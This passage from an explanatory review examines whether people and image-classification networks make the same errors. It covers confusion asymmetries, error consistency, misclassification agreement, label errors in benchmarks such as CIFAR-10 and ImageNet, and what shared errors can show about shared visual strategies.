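People's errors were slightly lopsided in many pairs of classes, while the networks' errors were very lopsided in fewer pairs. Training on distorted pictures (robustness training) made the networks' errors less lopsided than people's, but still in fewer pairs. A single measure that combines the degree of lopsidedness with the number of lopsided pairs can hide these differences, and on such a measure neither group of networks differed significantly from people.

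Each specialised network was trained on one distortion. Caglar and colleagues say they tested these networks on all the distortions, but the networks' 79% accuracy suggests that the results come mainly from the distortion each was trained on. The average for all networks is also not typical of standard networks, because about 78% of the matrices in it come from a separate group of networks trained on distorted pictures.

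Most networks' errors favoured several categories, and the most frequent wrong answer changed from one distortion to another. The category that most often ranked first among a network's errors did so in only 21 to 46% of conditions, compared with 73% for people.

### How breadth depends on the number of answers

A single extra mistake makes a pair unequal, so breadth depends heavily on the number of pictures and errors. Suppose a person mistakes 10% of cats for dogs and 10% of dogs for cats in the long run. With 50 pictures of each, the two counts will still differ in 87% of experiments.

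Chance could produce much of the human result in the same way. The supplement to *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* reports that each person usually saw ten pictures per category at each distortion level, or 50 or 60 for the whole group. If people got 56% of 55 pictures per category right and scattered their errors evenly over the other 15 categories, chance alone would give a breadth of about 0.77 and a strength of about 0.03, close to the observed 0.712 and 0.042. Errors with no preferred direction would look much like the broad, weak asymmetries that Caglar and colleagues interpret as a sign that people judge similarity by degrees.

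Caglar and colleagues acknowledge that breadth rises with the number of answers. When they randomly removed answers from the group's matrices until these had as many as one person's, breadth fell to 0.33, almost the same as the 0.32 for individual people. The number of answers therefore explains why individuals have less breadth than the group. But 0.33 is also well below the networks' 0.535, so people's lead in breadth depends on combining the answers of several people. A fair comparison would give people and networks equal numbers of pictures and errors.

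Caglar and colleagues also compared people with 15 newer models, including transformers, but had about 308 answers per category from people and only about 77 from each model. Breadth was 0.92 for people and between 0.45 and 0.72 for the model families. If errors were scattered evenly at people's 62% accuracy, reducing the answers per category from 308 to 77 would lower breadth from about 0.90 to 0.79. The difference in the number of answers can therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

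The finding about robustness training has a similar problem. The specialised networks made about half as many errors as people, so fewer pairs can differ. In the example with 55 pictures per category, raising accuracy from 56% to 79% lowers breadth from 0.77 to about 0.64. The three standard networks are a better comparison because they made about as many errors as people.

Strength also depends on the number of answers. Caglar and colleagues report that individual people had strengths between 0.024 and 0.043, far below those of the standard networks. But with ten pictures per category, the smallest possible difference above zero is 0.1, so an average of such differences can't be below 0.1. The individual values may be averages over all pairs, including the equal ones, in which case they aren't comparable with the other strengths.

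There is better evidence that the networks' errors are unusually concentrated. Caglar and colleagues compared the share of errors in the category that attracted the most with the share expected by chance at the same density of errors. It was 28 percentage points above chance for networks and 9 points above for people, which agrees with the earlier entropy results. In the robustness-trained networks, the top category's share was slightly below people's, so training on distortions had removed the excess.

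### A scale of human difficulty

A blur setting of 5 and a contrast of 5% can't be compared directly. Most studies either average over all strengths or choose levels that look equally hard. Xu and colleagues, in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, instead rank distortions by how much they reduce human accuracy. They used later data from Geirhos's group, with the same 16 categories and four people per condition.

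They convert accuracy a to log odds, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. A distortion's score is then

score = (average log odds with the distortion − average without it) / standard deviation without it

Without distortion, people's log odds of a correct answer averaged 2.14, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that lowers accuracy to 50% has log odds of 0, about 7.6 standard deviations below that average, so its score is about −7.6. Xu and colleagues used a statistical model to sort the scores into four groups, which they called reference, near, far and extreme. They left the extreme group out when comparing people with models because people were at chance in it.

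People's confusions depended more on how hard a distortion was than on its type. For example, moderate blur could produce confusions more like those from another moderate distortion than those from heavy blur. Xu and colleagues point out that some of the similarity among mild distortions may come from the small number of errors.

They then compared people with 31 models using error consistency and misclassification agreement. Misclassification agreement is kappa calculated on the answers to pictures that both observers got wrong. Observed agreement is the share of these pictures on which the wrong answers match. To get expected agreement, the researchers multiply the two observers' rates of using each answer on these pictures, then add up the products.

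Suppose a person and a network both misclassify the same 20 pictures and give the same wrong answer to eight, so observed agreement is 0.40. If each uses all 16 answers equally often, expected agreement is 0.06 and misclassification agreement is about 0.36. If instead the network answers "bottle" to all 20 and the person gives that answer to two, observed and expected agreement are both 0.10. Misclassification agreement is then zero, as it is whenever a network always gives the same wrong answer and a person only occasionally does.

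The two measures can give quite different results. At 5% contrast, people agreed strongly on which pictures they got wrong but much less on the wrong answers they gave. Under mild distortion, kappas between people were similar for noise and blur, but people gave the same wrong answer more often with noise. Xu and colleagues suggest that some mild distortions create "false leads", making a picture look like one particular other category.

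### Which models err most like people?

Xu and colleagues tested convolutional networks, vision transformers and vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. They averaged kappa and misclassification agreement for each model and divided the result by the same average for pairs of people.

With near distortions, convolutional networks and vision-language models agreed with people more than vision transformers did. With far distortions, vision transformers and vision-language models agreed with people more than convolutional networks did. (The paper's introduction gives the opposite order for convolutional networks and vision transformers, but its abstract matches the results.) Overall, no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

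These rankings can't be attributed to architecture alone. All the convolutional networks were trained on the standard ImageNet collection, while the vision-language models also learned from text. Xu and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the difference comes from training. They also count EfficientNet as a vision transformer, although it is a convolutional network.

Differences in accuracy may explain part of the reversal. The difficulty scale is based only on human accuracy, so models can be much more or less accurate than people at the same level, and that gap limits how high kappa can be. Suppose people get 80% of mildly distorted pictures right. A transformer with 95% accuracy could reach a kappa of at most 0.35 with them, while a convolutional network with 85% could reach 0.83. With strong distortions, the convolutional networks may be at a disadvantage instead. In the 2018 experiment,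 people scored 46% on noisy pictures and a residual network trained on ordinary photographs scored 6%, which limits kappa to 0.15.

Misclassification agreement doesn't have this limit, and the convolutional networks also scored very low on it under strong distortion, as one would expect if they gave the same few answers to most pictures. Researchers could equalize accuracy by choosing a separate noise level for each observer, as Geirhos and colleagues did in 2017, but then people and networks would no longer be judging the same images.

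## Why different systems fail on the same classes

People and all five of Ho-Phuoc's networks were least accurate on cats. A shared strategy could explain this, but so could several more ordinary causes, and more than one may affect the same class. The table lists five explanations, with what each predicts and a control that would help isolate it.

| Explanation | Weak classes | Confused pairs | Individual images | Control |
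|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image lacks the information | Those with many tiny or blurry pictures | Wrong answers vary | Everyone misses the same pictures | Show a larger, sharper version |
| The classes look alike | The same for almost any observer | The same for almost any observer | Agreement mainly on borderline pictures | Test a very simple program, or replace one of the classes |
| The label is wrong | Those with the most wrong labels | Both observers give the true class | Agreement on a few pictures | Ask new people to relabel the pictures |
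| The network learned from human labels | Those that labellers found hard | The labellers' own mistakes, in the same direction | The network errs on the kinds of picture that labellers got wrong | Train without human labels |
| Both use the same strategy | The same | The same | About as much agreement as between two people, even within a class | Change one feature and see whether both change their answers |

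All five explanations could account for cats ranking last, so a ranking of classes can't distinguish between them. Knowing which classes are confused with each other doesn't help much more. On the German traffic signs, a linear classifier made the same broad confusions as people, which one would expect if the classes simply look alike.

The control for missing information can also help separate the causes of a shared error. Suppose a person and a network both misclassify a cat at 32 pixels across, and then both see a sharp version at a size they are used to. If both recognise it, the small picture probably lacked the detail they needed. If only the person does, the network has some further difficulty with that cat, and the shared error may have had two different causes.

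### Agreement from class difficulty alone

Error consistency (kappa) compares two observers image by image, but it can be above zero even when all they have in common is doing worse on the same class. Suppose there are equal numbers of cats and ships, each observer gets 70% of the cats and 95% of the ships right, and their errors are independent within each class.

| | Both right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
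|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Ships | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0 |
| All pictures | 0.69625 | 0.04625 | 0.7425 | 0.711 | 0.11 |

In the last row, expected agreement is 0.825² + 0.175² ≈ 0.711, based on the overall accuracy of 82.5%. This calculation treats every picture as equally hard, but both observers make most of their errors on cats, so their errors coincide more often than the formula predicts. Calculating kappa separately for cats and ships removes this effect.

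For two observers with the same accuracy in each class and independent errors within it, the pooled value is

kappa = variance of accuracy across classes / (average accuracy × (1 − average accuracy))

Here that is 0.125² / (0.825 × 0.175), or about 0.11.

On CIFAR-10, differences in accuracy between classes probably produce little of the agreement. The number of images that all six of Ho-Phuoc's students got right had a standard deviation of 87 per 1,000 between classes. If error rates vary in proportion, accuracy has a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, which would produce a kappa of only 0.01. Twice that spread would produce about 0.05. The kappa between two students reached 0.27, so most of their agreement must have come from particular images.

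Observers can also agree on particular images without sharing a strategy. Suppose half of the cats are small and half are large, and each observer gets 50% of the small ones and 90% of the large ones right. Average accuracy on cats is still 70%, but kappa within the cat class is now 0.19. Over all the pictures it is 0.25, nearly as high as between two students, although the observers share only a difficulty with small cats. Calculating kappa separately for small and large cats would remove this effect too, but researchers can only do this for causes of difficulty they have thought to measure.

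Comparing the wrong answers has the same problem. Xu and colleagues calculate misclassification agreement over all the pictures that both observers got wrong, whatever their true class. Suppose half of these are cats, which each observer calls "dog" 80% of the time and "frog" 20%. The other half are ships, which each calls "airplane" 80% of the time and "truck" 20%. If the observers choose independently, their answers match on 68% of the pictures, while the formula puts chance agreement at 34%. Misclassification agreement is therefore 0.52, and it too falls to zero when calculated within each class.

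In their studies of everyday objects, Rajalingham et al. and Qian et al. avoided the effect of class difficulty by comparing each picture only with others of the same class.

### Images that every network gets right or wrong

*Trivial or Impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) found that ImageNet images differ extremely in difficulty. The study tested eleven very different networks, including transformers, on the 50,000 validation images. All eleven were right on the same 46.0% of the images, labelled "trivial", and wrong on the same 11.5%, labelled "impossible", though one passage in the paper allows one exception among the eleven. Only the remaining 42.5% could show differences between the networks.

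In a more controlled experiment, the researchers compared thirteen networks with an average accuracy of about 69%. Most shared an 18-layer design but differed in details such as their random starting weights or the order of their training images. If all images were equally hard and the errors independent, all thirteen networks would be right on about 0.8% of the images. Instead, all thirteen were right on 48.2% and wrong on 14.3%. Kappa between networks was about 0.7, whether the researchers changed the architecture or only allowed small random variations in the hardware's calculations.

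The two extreme groups can produce most of this agreement. To reach 69% overall, the networks must have got about 56% of the images outside these groups right. Even if their errors on those images were independent, kappa over the whole set would be about 0.57.

When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, kappa between many pairs of networks fell close to zero. Removing these images lowers kappa slightly on its own, because every pair agreed on them. For example, kappa for eleven independent networks with 90% accuracy would fall from 0 to about −0.05, which is far too small a change to explain the drop. A fairer test would still use one set of networks to choose the images and another to measure agreement.

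A high kappa can therefore come mostly from images that nearly every network gets right or nearly every network gets wrong, but it does not explain why the networks agree on them. They may fail on the same images because they share a strategy. If every network relied on texture, for instance, they would all fail on pictures with misleading textures, and those pictures would count as "impossible".

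The researchers showed nine people 149 pairs of images, each with one image that was trivial for the networks and one that was impossible, and asked them to pick the one that would be easier for a network. They were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, with individual scores ranging from 72% to 89%. Some of the difficulty must therefore be visible to people, which supports the more ordinary explanations of shared errors. But these people predicted the networks' errors and didn't classify the images themselves, so the result doesn't show that they would have failed on the same ones.

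Eight people then described 300 of the images. Average network accuracy was 64% on images with a clear main category and 37% on those without one. It was 61% on images that presented objects normally and 34% on those that presented them very oddly.

People seem to have less trouble with the images that divide networks. Meding and colleagues checked the results of an earlier experiment for 607 of these images and found that all four human participants had given the same answer on 85%. But those participants chose among only 16 broad categories, while the networks had 1,000 classes.

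Difficulty also varied by class. About 60% of bird images were trivial and fewer than 5% were impossible, while for a group of tools, containers and other objects, 20% were trivial and 10% impossible. Pooling all the classes therefore adds some agreement between systems because some classes are harder than others.

### How many labels are wrong?

Meding and colleagues concluded that label errors explain only a small part of this pattern, but they relied on an audit that finds only some of the errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a trained network to flag images whose labels it gave a low probability. Five online workers then compared each flagged image with examples of the labeled class and of the class the network predicted instead. The researchers counted the label as wrong if fewer than three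 workers agreed with it.

| Benchmark | Images | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST test set | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 test set | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 test set | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

These rates are minimums, because nobody checked the images that the network hadn't flagged. When experts looked at a sample of unflagged ImageNet images, they found problems with about 16% of the labels.

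Relabelling every image revealed many wrong labels in the "impossible" group. Guo kept only the ImageNet images that four particular models all got wrong. These made up 10.8% of the images, close to Meding and colleagues' 11.5%, and 41% of them had wrong labels. Among the images that 66 networks all missed, 61% had wrong labels, and another 26% had correct labels but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object for which no network named a class that was present. Label errors are probably a major reason why networks all "fail" on the same ImageNet images.

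Guo found that 0.8% of CIFAR-10's test labels differ from the most common answer in CIFAR-10H, so the two audits put the error rate between 0.5% and 0.8%. Not all of these labels are clearly wrong. The workers agreed on the network's alternative for only 18 of the 54 errors that Northcutt and colleagues reported, and reached no majority on 32, which suggests that many of those 32 pictures are too unclear to label.

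Even 54 doubtful images matter when observers are accurate. The average person in Ho-Phuoc's experiment made about 609 errors on the test set, and the best network made 304. If both were counted wrong on all 54 images and their other errors were independent, kappa would be about 0.11, already within the range of 0.09 to 0.30 that Ho-Phuoc's figures allow. The effect is largest among the images that the best classifiers get wrong. In Guo's strictest tests on CIFAR-10, every classifier missed the same 13 to 36 images, and about half of those had wrong labels.

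Wrong labels can also look like ordinary confusions between similar classes. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that for 77 to 93% of the crowd's wrong labels in CIFAR-10N, the true class was the closest other class according to a trained model. If a picture of a dog is labelled "cat", a person and a network that both correctly answer "dog" will add to the apparent confusion between cats and dogs.

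Labels can also be missing, as when a picture shows two listed classes but the benchmark accepts only one. Pang, Tan and colleagues (2025) treat missing and wrong labels separately in *When VLMs Meet Image Classification*, which revises six test sets. Missing labels hardly seem to affect CIFAR-10, because Northcutt and colleagues' workers found none among the flagged images. Pang and colleagues give CIFAR-10's original labels a score of 0.975, but they use only 100 images and a formula that penalises every label given, so the score doesn't mean that 2.5% of the labels are wrong.

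### Networks that learn without human labels

A network could do poorly on the same classes as people because people labelled its training data. If labellers often called cats "dogs", the network would learn to do the same.

There is some evidence that networks pick up labellers' habits. Northcutt and colleagues scored 34 networks on 1,428 mislabelled ImageNet images for which the workers had agreed on a correction. NASNet, a large network, ranked first against the wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger networks learn the labellers' systematic mistakes more closely.

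But the selection of images may have favoured ResNet-18, because the researchers used a related network, ResNet-50, both to flag the images and to propose the corrections. Networks similar to ResNet-50 would tend to agree with the corrected labels. The researchers report the same pattern on CIFAR-10, but only 18 images there had an agreed correction, so a single image changes a network's score by more than five percentage points.

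Training networks without labels is a more direct control. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) compares networks trained with and without labels. Networks of different kinds agreed on which images they got wrong as much as networks of the same kind did. Neither kind made errors like people's, although people's errors agreed with one another's at an average kappa of 0.32. Human labels therefore can't be the main reason networks resemble one another.

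Kataoka and colleagues' network showed that broad confusions among animals or among vehicles don't require human labels either. Liu and colleagues' networks resembled one another more than they resembled people, even when trained on crowd labels. People still have some influence without labels, because they choose what to photograph and how to frame it.

Meding and colleagues also replaced the photographs with 100 classes of random noise, numbering each class by the standard deviation of its pixel values. Every label was correct by construction, and no person had judged any of the images. Networks still agreed strongly on which images they got wrong, and some classes were much harder than others. These results are expected given how similar some of the classes are. The noise in class 2 varies twice as much as the noise in class 1, but the noise in class 100 varies only about 1% more than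 the noise in class 99, so any observer that judges how much the pixels vary would find the high-numbered classes harder to tell apart.

### Networks as models of human vision

Vision scientists who use networks as models of the human visual system have reasons to take shared errors seriously. Engineers usually train a network to give correct answers, without directly rewarding human mistakes. If it makes them anyway, the task may have led it to a solution like the brain's. Linsley and colleagues cite work in which a network trained only to classify objects matched recorded neural responses better than one trained directly to predict them. They also cite repeated findings that networks agree more with human decisions as they become more accurate.

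Recent papers draw strong conclusions from such similarities. Kataoka and colleagues describe what their network learned as "well aligned with human cognition", partly because of its confusion matrix. *A Turing Test for Artificial Nets devoted to model Human Vision* (2025) has a section headed "Deep Neural Networks are the Best Models of the Human Visual System".

A shared error supports a shared strategy only to the extent that the strategy predicts it better than other explanations do. Suppose cats have a 90% chance of being the weakest class for both observers under a shared strategy, and an 80% chance under the other explanations. Someone who began with even odds and then saw this result should raise the probability of a shared strategy only from 50% to 53%. Now suppose that, within each class and on correctly labelled images, the two observers agree as closely as two people do. If that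 agreement is 50% likely under a shared strategy and 5% likely under the other explanations, the probability rises from 50% to 91%. These numbers are invented, but they show why overlap within classes can in principle be good evidence of a shared strategy, even though a shared weak class is poor evidence.

The critics say current networks don't pass such tests. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley and colleagues reject the idea that a more accurate network must be a better model of biology. Some of the reported rise in agreement may also come from networks catching up with humans in accuracy, because a large difference in accuracy limits how high kappa can be.

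Qian and colleagues' decision variable correlation doesn't have this limit, and by that measure other kinds of training did not bring networks closer to monkeys. The average correlation with the monkeys was 0.29 for standard networks, 0.24 for networks trained on larger or more varied image collections, and 0.27 for networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to images. These networks agreed closely with one another, at 0.69, so they had become more alike but no closer to the monkeys. The recordings came from only two monkeys, so the small differences between the groups of networks matter less than the lack of any improvement.

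A more basic objection is that even closely matching errors on ordinary photographs can't reveal a strategy, because shape, texture and background usually all indicate the same answer. Geirhos and colleagues argue for artificial images that separate these features. They note that neuroscientists also used unnatural images, showing animals simple bars to discover how cells early in the visual system respond. *A Turing Test for Artificial Nets devoted to model Human Vision* also calls for tests that go beyond overall scores such as Brain-Score, including comparisons with psychophysical experiments, which measure how people's responses change as a stimulus changes. The subtitle of *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025), "When the Best-Fitting Model Isn't the Right One", suggests a related concern.

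Suppose a person and a network each recognise 90 of 100 cats and miss the same ten. An experimenter then covers the cats' ears in one copy of each picture and, as a control, an equally large patch of background in another. Covering the background doesn't change either score. With the ears covered, the person recognises 70 cats and the network 88. The person therefore relied on the ears much more than the network did, even though both made the same errors on the original pictures.

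Strategies can sometimes be separated without controlled changes. If a person and the network agree much less than two people do on unaltered pictures, that can count against a shared strategy. Controlled changes also have a weakness, because the network may lack practice with altered pictures. Training it on pictures with random patches covered would help, but might also change which features it relies on. And if covering the ears had made each observer misclassify 20 more cats, this would show only that both depend on the ears, possibly in different ways.
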